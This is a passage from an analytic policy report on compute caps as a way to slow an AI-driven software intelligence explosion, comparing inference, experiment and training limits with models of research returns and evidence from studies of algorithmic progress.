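Better disclosure would help with both unknowns, because estimates of r depend on the growth rate of efficiency. In Tadepalli's simulations, learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all his other inputs together. He suggests that policymakers who want to slow AI could limit efficiency progress directly. At his central estimate, cutting the returns by about 6% would prevent an explosion in the model. But such a limit would depend on the same measurements of efficiency.

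A regulator could also manage without an estimate of r by monitoring the pace of progress and tightening the cap whenever the pace rose. If λ is 0.6, the regulator would have to cut the cap by a factor of 1.17 to cancel a 10% increase in pace. But if r is 1.2, the loop would speed up only gradually, and published estimates of efficiency growth are uncertain by a factor of two or more in each direction, so the regulator might not notice the increase for many months.

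Slow reviews are a problem even with perfect measurements. Software that doubles every two months at a steady pace improves 64-fold in a year, so a cap set to allow 1,000 researcher-equivalents would allow 64,000 by the next yearly review. If the cap stays fixed between reviews and r is 1.2, the loop speeds up and the yearly gain is about 216-fold. If r is 2, the equation reaches infinity after 9.6 months, before the first review. Real software would reach some limit first, but a yearly review would still be too late.

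Quarterly reviews would work much better. In the same example, the pace would rise by 12% between reviews if r is 1.2, and by 45% if r is 2, before the next cut brought it back down. At today's estimated gain of threefold a year, even yearly reviews would be enough if r is 1.2, since each cut would be only 1.2-fold. But reviews would have to become more frequent just as a takeoff began. Progress can also come in jumps. Epoch AI's February review cites an estimate that individual improvements made after the main training run are usually worth a 5- to 30-fold increase in training computation. A similar jump in running efficiency could multiply the AI workforce within days.

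Each cut to the cap would also leave a company with chips it could no longer use to run AI researchers. If r were 2 and software doubled every two months, seven eighths of the capacity that originally ran them would have to be idle or do other work after a year. Meanwhile, according to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The pressure to raise the cap or get round it would grow with every review.

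A law could avoid the delay by lowering the cap automatically on fixed dates, for example by half each year. But this schedule would hold progress steady only if software improved at exactly the expected pace. If software improved faster, the cap would fall too slowly, so progress would speed up and the schedule would lag further behind. If the cap fell too quickly, progress would slow and the cap would become tighter than necessary, but the regulator would have time to correct the mistake.

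## Would the cap have to cover experiments as well as AI labour?

A cap on inference alone could still slow the feedback loop, but nobody can predict well by how much. AI research needs experiments as well as thinking, and a company under such a cap could move chips from running AI researchers to running experiments. Whether this would make up for the lost thinking depends on how well experiments can replace it, and the most direct study of that question has produced two opposite results. In the examples below, the effect of cutting inference to a tenth ranges from no reduction in research effort to a 15-fold reduction. Cutting all research computing to a tenth reduces research effort tenfold in every example.

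### Thinking and experiments

A researcher with an idea for a better training method can reason about whether it will work or test it by training a small model. Careful reasoning reduces the number of test runs needed, but some questions can't be settled without one. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more computing per researcher. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

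The usual formula keeps σ constant:

F = [αE^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

F is effective research effort, which replaces R in the growth equation. E is experimental compute, L is research labour by people and AI, and α is the weight on experiments. When σ is 1, the formula becomes F = E^α × L^(1−α).

Suppose α is 0.5 and a company starts with one unit of each input, so F is also 1. It then gets 100 times as much labour but no more experimental compute. If σ is 2, F rises to 30. If σ is 1, it rises to 10. If σ is 0.5, it rises only to 1.98, and no amount of labour could push it past 2.

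If the company then loses nine tenths of that enlarged workforce, its research effort falls by only 8% when σ is 0.5, because most of its researchers were waiting for experiments anyway. When σ is 2, it falls by 86%. The order reverses if the company instead loses nine tenths of its original workforce, when labour is still scarce. Research effort then falls by 82% when σ is 0.5, but by only 57% when σ is 2, because experiments can replace much of the lost labour.

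### Capping one input or both

These examples leave out the company's response to a cap. Suppose the company uses half its research chips to run AI researchers and half for experiments, again with α at 0.5. A regulator either cuts one of these uses to a tenth, and the company moves the freed chips to the other, or cuts the total to a tenth and lets the company divide it. The table shows how many times smaller research effort becomes, compared with an uncapped company with the same software. "Later" means that software has become a thousand times better at running AI researchers, while experiments need as much computing as before.

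| σ | Inference only, at first | Inference only, later | Experiments only, at first | Experiments only, later | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 1 (no effect) | 5.3 | 19 | 10 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 7.4 | 10 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 15 | 1.4 | 1 (no effect) | 10 |

With the duplication exponent, λ, at 0.6, progress slows by less than research effort falls. A tenfold drop in effort slows progress fourfold, and a 1.4-fold drop slows it only 1.2-fold.

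If AI labour and experiments are complements, a cap on inference slows the start of the takeoff but later stops constraining the company. With σ at 0.5, an uncapped company would eventually choose to spend only 3% of its research chips on AI researchers, which is below the 5% the cap allows, because it would have more of them than its experiments could occupy. If the inputs are substitutes, the cap slows research only a little at first, because extra experiments make up for the lost AI labour. It slows research much more later, when an uncapped company would be moving nearly all its chips to AI researchers.

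The cap's failure in the top row matters less because a shortage of experiments already restrains the loop there. Even without a cap, the thousandfold improvement in software raises a company's research effort less than fourfold, compared with about 500-fold when σ is 2. An inference cap therefore has the most effect where the danger of an explosion is greatest, though it has little effect in the early months.

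This depends on experiments needing as much compute as before. If better software reduces that compute as fast as it reduces the compute needed to run AI researchers, the balance between experiments and AI labour never shifts, and the "at first" columns apply throughout the takeoff. An inference cap would then be weaker than a combined cap at every stage, and much weaker if σ is 1 or more.

Aguirre's plan is closer to the inference-only case, because discarded trial models do not count towards the total for the model a company keeps. The company could run any number of experiments, as long as each stayed below 10^27 FLOP.

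### Estimates from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Laboratories would have bought a great deal more computing per employee if thinking and computing were substitutes, but only a little more if they were complements. The 27 observations, each covering one laboratory in one year, give a σ of 2.58 with a standard error of 0.34, which suggests that the two are strong substitutes.

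The other version of the analysis counts experiments instead of computing. It assumes that useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, so a laboratory whose models take ten times as much computing to train also needs ten times as much for each test. Measured this way, experiments have become more expensive relative to researchers' pay, and the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

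The choice between the versions also affects what an explosion requires. If σ is above 1, the returns to software research, r, must be above 1, as in the simple growth equation. If σ is below 1 and the supply of experiments is fixed, ideas must become easier to find as software improves. But if ideas did become easier to find, human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

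They checked the results in several ways. Using only DeepMind's data gives 2.30 and −0.01, and leaving out 2024, when AI may already have begun to help with research, changes little. But calculating the price of computing differently lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. They call this result similar, yet 0.89 indicates complements rather than substitutes, though it is only about one standard error below the dividing line.

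The data on research computing are the weakest part. Whitfill and Wu took a ratio from a news report, which said that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied it to every laboratory in every year. An error in this ratio affects σ only if the true ratio changes. Such changes could badly distort the second version, because assuming a constant ratio fixes the number of large experiments a laboratory can run. The staff numbers also include people in product and operations, and many of the salaries come from job advertisements and pay websites.

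Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive and suggest better ways to get an answer. A laboratory could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare what they achieve. Varying AI labour instead of human labour would be cheaper. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. Any of these would help a regulator decide what to cap.

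### Is there a speed limit?

If experiments complement thinking, adding AI researchers can speed up software progress only to a limit. Tom Davidson examines this objection to a software-only explosion in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Critics at Epoch AI had pointed to American manufacturing, where one study put the elasticity of substitution between labour and equipment at 0.7. This corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. With α at 0.5, unlimited AI labour could then make software progress at most six times as fast as today.

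Estimates of ρ from the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies a maximum speed between 2 and 100 times today's. Davidson thinks the value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. At −0.2 the maximum is about 30 times today's speed, and at 0 there is no maximum.

Davidson expects a weaker bottleneck than in manufacturing, for several reasons. The economic studies typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to equipment varied about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as a company's best employee instead of its median one, and their median guess was six times. Studies over longer periods also find weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because firms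 eventually reorganise around whatever they have plenty of. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AIs could reorganise AI research in days or weeks.

His most important argument for the cap is that software progress reduces the compute each experiment needs. When an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of the same ability. The number of experiments then grows along with the number of AI researchers, even though the number of chips stays the same.

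A sceptic can reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs matter, and that their number stays fixed. Davidson answers that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips. Yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. The number of researchers also grew greatly, so extra thinking may have made up for the lost experiments, but that would be evidence that thinking can replace experiments to some extent.

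Davidson also finds the low ceilings implausible. He doubts that trillions of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, since they could optimise every part of the process, design better experiments and stop failing ones early. His intuition is informed by conversations with AI researchers, and he accepts that a sceptic could simply believe in a low ceiling.

The ceiling is α^(1/ρ), so it also depends on α, the weight on experiments, which Davidson sets at 0.5 for convenience. A larger α lowers the ceiling sharply.

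| ρ | σ | Ceiling if α is 1/2 | Ceiling if α is 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 times today's pace | 1.5 times |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 | 2.8 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 7.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 58 |

These figures treat F as the pace of progress, with no allowance for duplication. With λ at 0.6, the ceiling of 32 becomes 8.

In a rough research note published by Forethought, Davidson concludes that bottlenecks probably won't matter much in the early stages of an explosion. Even then, the value of ρ within his range matters. With a thousand times as much labour as today and α at 0.5, progress is 32 times as fast if ρ is 0 but 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2. With 100,000 times as much labour, the figures are 316 and 20. He puts the chance of an explosion despite these bottlenecks at 10% to 40%, defining an explosion as software gains worth a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within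 a year.

### What the division of spending implies

Laboratories' budgets give another estimate of how much experiments matter. If a company minimises its costs, a 1% increase in an input that takes two thirds of its spending raises research effort by two thirds of a percent, and the same rule holds for any other share.

Ho and Whitfill use this rule to adjust their initial estimates of r, 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision. They estimate that computing accounts for 59% to 75% of research spending at leading laboratories, or about two thirds. If σ is 1 and experimental compute is fixed, doubling the AI workforce raises research effort by only 26%, and the effective returns are a third of r. The adjusted figures are 0.63 for language models and 0.42 for vision, both well below the 1 that an explosion requires. Only the top of their range for language models, 3.21, stays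 slightly above 1 after the adjustment.

The same assumption makes an inference cap much weaker. Even before the company moves any chips to experiments, a tenfold cut in AI labour would slow progress by a factor of 1.6, compared with 4.0 when labour is the only input.

The adjustment would be smaller if software progress reduced the computing needed for each experiment. If each doubling of the software level let a company run 1.4 times as many experiments on the same chips, the effective returns for language models would be 1.26 instead of 0.63, and an explosion would be possible again. The two-thirds share comes from laboratories in which people did nearly all the thinking, so it compares computing with salaries and can't show how a company would divide its chips between experiments and AI researchers.

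Figures on how companies use their chips are scarce. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent $3 billion on what the company called training, about $2 billion on research computing and $1.8 billion on inference, mostly for customers. The figures come from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last months of the year. Outsiders don't know how the company distinguished training from research, so Epoch AI combines the two, which gives the $5 billion of research computing mentioned earlier.

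Only a tenth of OpenAI's research computing went to final training runs, so a cap on AI researchers would have left most of that computing free for experiments. Experiments also used most of the research computing at Z.ai and MiniMax, although these companies spent only $216 million and $141 million on it over a year. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, because they can copy what already works. Z.ai does not fit that expectation. MiniMax does, because it devoted a larger share to final runs than OpenAI did, but a single family of video models accounts for much of that higher share.

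The 2024 division is out of date. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's projected spending on research compute at about $9 billion for 2025, and reports that the company has committed to about $50 billion of compute for all purposes in 2026, roughly triple the 2025 total. AI labour has probably taken a growing share of research compute, since OpenAI's use of it for coding agents rose 100-fold in six months.

A combined cap would bind sooner than a cap on inference alone. OpenAI's $9 billion of research computing in 2025 would rent about 514,000 H100s for a year at $2 an hour. A limit of 10^20 FLOP/s on all of a company's research computing, or about 100,000 H100s, would have cut that to about a fifth. With λ at 0.6, this would slow progress by a factor of about 2.7, whatever the value of σ. The same limit applied only to AI researchers would probably not bind today.

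A cap that covered experiments would also save regulators from having to separate them from inference, which is difficult. Reinforcement learning relies heavily on running the model, as Denain and Wu note, so testing a new reinforcement learning method consists largely of inference. So does generating artificial training data. A cap on all inference would restrict these experiments but not others, while a cap on AI labour alone would require someone to determine why each model was running.

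### Better choice of experiments

Researchers can also relieve a shortage of experiments by choosing them better. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. Each AI system designed experiments, had a separate coding agent run them on a single H100, and interpreted the results. The coding agent was the same in every run, and each attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time. They compared the AI systems with 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked with the same coding agent and the same limits.

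The best system, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best human attempt on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). If the best expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a certain score, Opus 5.5 would typically need about 17. Its attempts cost $282 each on average, including chips, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts.

In the formula, this has the same effect as multiplying E by 2.3. Because the ceiling on progress is proportional to E, a ceiling of 32 times today's pace would rise to about 74 times. The trend matters more than the present level, because the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. A year at the recent rate would have the same effect as 16 times as many chips for experiments, and would weaken an experiment bottleneck,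 or a cap on experiments, by the same factor.

Jaffe and Sherburn calculate how this could affect the feedback loop in Cunningham and colleagues' model, which left out improvements in choosing experiments. If AI directed all research, the loop could sustain itself over most of the plausible range of values. If a third of research spending still went to people, the loop could sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. They call these calculations naive extrapolations because the results depend on the trend continuing and carrying over to research at the largest laboratories.

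There are good reasons to doubt that it would carry over fully. The tasks fit on one chip and give quick, clear scores, while the most important experiments at a large laboratory may use thousands of chips and have ambiguous results. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The final scores that models reach, regardless of how much computing they use, have improved steadily but have not accelerated recently. Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 submissions and found no component new to the research literature. The models were good at tuning and combining known methods, which may stop yielding gains sooner than inventing new ones would.

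The models also had weaknesses that experts did not. The experts who did best first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was due to chance.

More thinking seems to improve the choice of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn ran Opus 5.0 at several levels of reasoning effort, and it used experimental compute more efficiently as it produced more tokens. In the most demanding version, it had to keep thinking between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It often wrote down predictions in advance and decided what result would make it stop an experiment early. This version used experimental compute 1.38 times as efficiently as the ordinary maximum setting and cost 53% more in total. The confidence interval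 for the efficiency gain runs from 0.86 to 2.18, however, so the result is consistent with no gain.

That is direct but weak evidence that AI labour can replace some experiments. It also means that a tight inference cap would make each experiment less productive, because the AI researchers would have less time to plan it. The 2.3-fold advantage of Opus 5.5 comes from a test that counted chip time for experiments but, apart from a limit of 120 hours of elapsed time, did not restrict how many tokens a model could use for thinking. Running the same test with a fixed token allowance would show how much of the advantage would remain under a cap.

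## How much software progress can be made with little compute?

Researchers have found many important improvements to AI software with very little computing, but some of the most valuable ones have their full benefit only in large training runs. About half of the innovations behind two leading open models would have been possible on eight H100 chips. But two changes whose benefits grow with scale may account for most of the gains in training efficiency up to 2023. A cap on running models would still let companies discover such improvements and use them in ever larger training runs. Freezing training as well would probably slow software progress much more, unless AI researchers learned to find improvements that work at a fixed scale.

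### What 36 innovations cost to develop

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the operations used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, and recorded the combined speed of the chips.

These two quantities correspond to two kinds of cap. A cap on total operations gives a developer an allowance, such as 10^21 FLOP a month. A hardware cap limits the combined speed of the chips a developer may own and use, for example to that of five H100s. The difference matters because some innovations need a lot of one quantity and very little of the other.

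| Innovation | What it does | Operations | Chips, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Network design behind most language models | 4 × 10^19 | Under 0.1 |
| ZeRO (2019) | Divides the memory needed for training among chips | Negligible | 50 |
| PTD-P (2021) | Combines three ways of dividing training among chips | Negligible | 480 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | Balance model size against quantity of data | 10^23 | Unknown |
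| FlashAttention (2022) | Moves less data in and out of a chip's slower memory | 6 × 10^20 | 2.5 |
| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 4 × 10^23 | Unknown |

Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations. Most of these do the same mathematics more efficiently, so a short test on many chips is enough to check them.

Barnett found that either of two caps would have ruled out only about half of the innovations: a hardware cap of eight H100s, or a cap on total operations of roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP, the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. The hardware cap would have hindered progress even less than this suggests. Of the 23 innovations with known hardware, nine needed more than eight H100s, but seven of those nine are methods for spreading training over many chips, which a laboratory with only eight would have little use for.

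However, these averages span a period in which the operations used per innovation grew 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4) and the hardware speed grew 2.1-fold a year (1.4 to 2.8). The GPT-2 cap would have allowed 21 of the 28 innovations from before 2024, but none of the eight from 2024. The hardware used for the 2024 innovations is unknown, so the finding about eight H100s covers only earlier ones.

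Researchers under a hardware cap can also run their experiments for longer. Eight H100s working at 40% of their rated speed perform about 10^23 FLOP in a year. That is enough for three of the eight innovations from 2024, while multi-token prediction would take almost four years. A cap of eight H100s would therefore have slowed recent research considerably, even where it didn't prevent it.

If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will use about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP. Those H100s would run at only a hundredth of the speed that Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s allows. At 2.1-fold growth a year, the median innovation would reach the cap in about 2034.

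The catalogue probably understates how much compute the research used. It omits failed experiments, the earlier work each innovation built on, and later tests of whether the innovation still worked in larger models. It also omits secret work at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and everything developers do after pretraining, including the reinforcement learning behind recent reasoning models. But these researchers had plenty of compute and little reason to save it. Under a cap, they could have run smaller experiments and stopped unpromising ones earlier. Barnett concludes that compute caps would dramatically slow software progress only if they were very tight. However, he counts innovations without measuring how much each one helped, so the half that would still be possible under a cap could account for most of the progress or very little of it.

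### Improvements that need scale

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) separates compute-independent innovations, which help at every scale, from compute-dependent ones, which do little for small models and a lot for large ones. It tries to measure their value as compute-equivalent gain. A new method that reaches the same performance with a third of the training computation has a threefold gain.

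One study estimates from published results that the Transformer brought a 20- to 50-fold gain, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, a 7- to 11-fold gain. It classes both as compute-dependent. The compute-independent methods it examined gain much less. Layer normalisation, which keeps the values inside a network in a steady range, and rotary embeddings, which encode each token's position in the text, gain about 1.7-fold each.

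Sanderson and colleagues then trained small versions of GPT-2 with 50 million and 110 million parameters. They counted how many training steps each modified version needed to match the unmodified one. A gain below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
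| Both, plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The last two changes simplify how a model relates tokens to one another. Both are compute-dependent in this classification, and both did better in the larger model, though neither improved on the unmodified version.

The 3.5-fold gain shows that useful progress is possible with very little compute. But the gain fell by half in a model about twice the size, even though this class of innovations should help equally at every scale. The models were also tiny, and training stopped after 50,000 steps, whereas the full-size version needs about 600,000. The experiments are therefore weak evidence for or against similar gains in large models.

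Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this more thoroughly in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found that scale matters even more. By adding and removing improvements in small models, they tried to reproduce an earlier estimate that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for better data, mixture-of-experts models and better ways of splitting text into tokens still left the total below 100.

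They then trained both designs at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolated to about 10^22 FLOP, the training compute of a typical notable model in 2023, the advantage is 352-fold. The Chinchilla rebalancing of model size and data contributes another 3.7-fold, and everything else 2.6-fold. The total is about 3,400-fold, and the Transformer and Chinchilla changes, whose gains depend on scale, account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) had also found that the Chinchilla gain grows with scale, from 1.75-fold for models the size of GPT-2 to 4-fold for Google's much larger PaLM.

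If this is right, much of what looked like a steady flow of discoveries came from using a few old discoveries in bigger training runs. The measured rate of progress then depends on which architecture is the baseline. In one example from Gundlach and colleagues, a company trains ever larger mixture-of-experts models. Their efficiency rises 63% a year relative to the LSTM, but doesn't rise relative to an ordinary Transformer, because their advantage over it is always twofold.

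The size of the effect is uncertain. The 2023 figure comes from extending the trend about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM in the experiments, so a small error in the slope would change the figure greatly. Epoch AI says that better data may explain much of the progress, and that models improved in the year before its February 2026 review without much growth in training compute. The study doesn't cover training methods introduced after 2023. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* suggests that reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before it can learn from its successes, but finds no conclusive evidence.

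However, one result suggests that small models can improve a great deal when people work hard on them. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. None of this gain came from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, because GPT-2 was already a Transformer. Some of it probably came from using chips better rather than from needing fewer operations.

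### When training compute stops growing

Most models of the feedback loop assume that better algorithms and more training compute can replace each other. They define capability as C = A × T, where A is the efficiency of the algorithms and T is training compute. In these models, doubling A helps as much as doubling T, and better algorithms can raise C without limit even if T is fixed.

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider the opposite extreme:

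C = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 has no effect, because the training runs are too small to exploit the better algorithms. Capability stays at T² until T grows. With fixed training compute, automating research could then produce a burst of progress but not an explosion.

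This is a limiting case, not an estimate, but a weaker version of the effect could still stop the loop from accelerating. In Cunningham and colleagues' summary of the scale experiments, pretraining efficiency rose about 2.5-fold a year at the frontier but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If research staff grew 2.4-fold a year, as Tadepalli estimates, the returns to software research, r, are about 1.05 at the frontier and 0.46 at small scale, and an explosion requires r above 1. The calculation covers only pretraining, and r could be different at a fixed but much larger scale.

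Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model how slower compute growth would affect METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that AI completes half the time. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and algorithms improve only through experiments, which also need compute. Since the time horizon and compute both grew at steady exponential rates between 2019 and 2025, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional. If compute took twice as long to double, so would the time horizon.

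They checked part of this with the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which models of different sizes share nearly the same algorithms. Task length rose with training compute at a similar rate in both, though the gains levelled off slightly in the largest models. They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending forecasts, which imply slower growth from about 2028. AI would first complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029, and would reach 80% reliability on them seven years later than the past trend suggests. If the levelling off is real, the delays would be longer, with week-long tasks delayed by seven years instead of two.

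The forecast can't show whether a software-only explosion is possible, because it assumes that research labour does not limit progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and test a version that includes human researchers. In that version, halving the growth of compute slows the growth of task length by about 45% instead of 50%. With the same inputs and no growth in compute, hiring at OpenAI's past rate would increase task length by only about 15% a year in the long run. Neither version includes AI researchers whose numbers grow as software improves. The model also fits poorly with METR's recent finding that progress at Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute.

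### What the evidence means for a cap

Barnett's catalogue is compatible with the scale experiments because it covers the compute needed to discover an improvement, while they cover the compute needed to benefit from it. The Transformer was developed on hardware with less computing power than a single H100, yet its advantage over the LSTM may have grown to several hundredfold in large training runs. The Chinchilla scaling laws took a lot of compute both to discover and to benefit from, and their development used about 50 times as many operations as the GPT-2 cap would allow. These were the two most valuable changes, and a tight cap on experiments would have blocked or delayed the scaling laws but not the Transformer.

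A cap that applied only to running models would not restrict experiments or training. Companies could keep enlarging their training runs and get growing gains from existing methods without extra AI labour. If these gains make up most of software progress, an inference cap would slow progress less than the growth equation predicts, because the equation treats all software progress as the result of research effort.

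The cap would still restrict the thinking that research requires, which Barnett's catalogue leaves out. AI researchers, unlike human ones, need chips to think. Suppose that the eight researchers behind the Transformer each worked on it full-time for six months. On the earlier central assumptions, AI researchers would need about 6 × 10^19 operations to do the same work, slightly more than all the experiments in the paper used. Today's agents would probably need hundreds or thousands of times as many. For ideas that take little compute to test, running the AI researchers could therefore use most of the compute, and an inference cap low enough to bind could slow the discovery of such ideas a good deal.

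Freezing the size of training runs as well would cut off the gains from scale. Forethought, using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, calculates that efficiency at a fixed 10^18 FLOP doubled about every 13 months, compared with every 7 months when training runs kept growing. Most of the slower gain came from a single discovery, the Transformer. Limits on training may therefore stay useful for longer than critics expect, in which case governments would have less need to restrict research itself.

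Aguirre's separate limit of 10^27 FLOP would act as such a freeze, though perhaps not immediately. The compute used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, a company training at 10^26 FLOP would reach the limit in about 20 months.

Some improvements would enlarge the AI workforce even if training were frozen. Multi-query attention made almost no difference to training speed in its original test, but it cut the time to generate each token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, mainly by reducing the data that chips must fetch from memory. If a cap limits chip capacity rather than operations performed, an improvement like this lets a company run many more AI researchers without a larger training run.

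### Would automated researchers follow the same path?

Past research is an imperfect guide because human researchers nearly always expected to have more compute soon. This gave them more reason to look for methods that would pay off in larger models than to get the most out of a fixed amount of compute. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this could explain why progress has depended on scale. AI systems doing research under a long-term limit might focus on improvements that work within it, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

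AI researchers might also find many such improvements quickly. In Forethought's picture, each increase in training compute makes a new set of discoveries possible, and researchers find more of them as more people get access to that much compute. A freeze at 10^27 FLOP could leave AI researchers with many discoveries that people had barely begun to look for. Progress after such a freeze might be much faster than the history of small models suggests.

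There are also reasons to expect the old pattern to persist. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas work in small models but fail in large ones. Other ideas look useless until models are big enough. For example, training GPT-2 to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time, so researchers with only small models could have wrongly dropped the idea.

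The little direct evidence on AI researchers suggests that they would make limited software progress with little compute. In a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Returns to human work diminished much more slowly, with each further 1% gain in speed taking an estimated $2,500 of labour. Agents that mostly find easy adjustments would quickly run out of improvements at a fixed scale of experiment, however many agents a company could run. Newer agents may do better, and repeating the experiment with each generation would show whether progress stalls later.

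## Which other limits would slow the loop, and how do they compare?

A limit on computing slows the feedback loop without changing its tendency to accelerate. A limit on efficiency progress can remove that tendency but hardly slows the loop at first. Requiring people to do part of the research can both slow the loop and remove its tendency to accelerate, provided the research can't go ahead without their part and they actually do it. A ban on AI-run research would end the loop, but the American proposals for one don't yet specify what it would cover.

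Each measure acts on a different part of the growth equation

g = δ R^λ A^(−β)

where R is research effort, A is the software level, and λ and β are the duplication and idea-difficulty exponents. The table applies each measure to the earlier example, in which λ is 0.6, β is 0.5 and the returns to software research, r, are 1.2. At onset, AI supplies 8.2 times as much labour as a human team of fixed size, and software doubles every two months.

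| Measure | What it changes | First doubling (months) | Tenth doubling (months) | All ten (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | Nothing | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Inference compute cut to a tenth | AI labour | 5.7 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| The same cut as a share of total compute, which triples yearly | AI labour, less each year | 5.2 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Efficiency returns held at 1 | How fast AI labour grows relative to idea difficulty | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
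| A fifth of tasks reserved for people | Ceiling on R | 2.1 | 18 | 5.5 |
| Half of tasks reserved for people | Ceiling on R | 3.7 | 71 | 20 |
| No AI research labour | R is human only | 9.1 | 205 | 56 |

These are calculations from the equation, not forecasts, and they assume that AI can do every task the law allows it to do. Hiring would greatly shorten the longest times, as it did in the earlier example without AI.

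### Budgets and shares of computing

Barnett's example of a budget for total operations is 10^21 FLOP a month, which averages 3.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s, less than half the rated speed of one H100. On the earlier central assumptions, that budget would support about 190 AI researchers if the company ran no experiments.

A budget that renews every month works much like a rate cap with the same average, so a tenfold cut slows progress by the same factor of 10^λ. Companies would gain little by using it in bursts. If λ is 0.6, using a year's allowance in one month makes progress 4.4 times as fast for that month but leaves nothing for the other eleven, so the year's total progress is only about 37% of what even use would have achieved.

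The main advantage of a budget is that its renewal can depend on good behaviour. Barnett suggests resetting it only after an audit confirms that nobody used the operations for prohibited work. Chips could count their own operations, or a central cloud service could allocate the budget. A limit on the chips a company may own would instead need a chip registry and a way to verify where the chips are.

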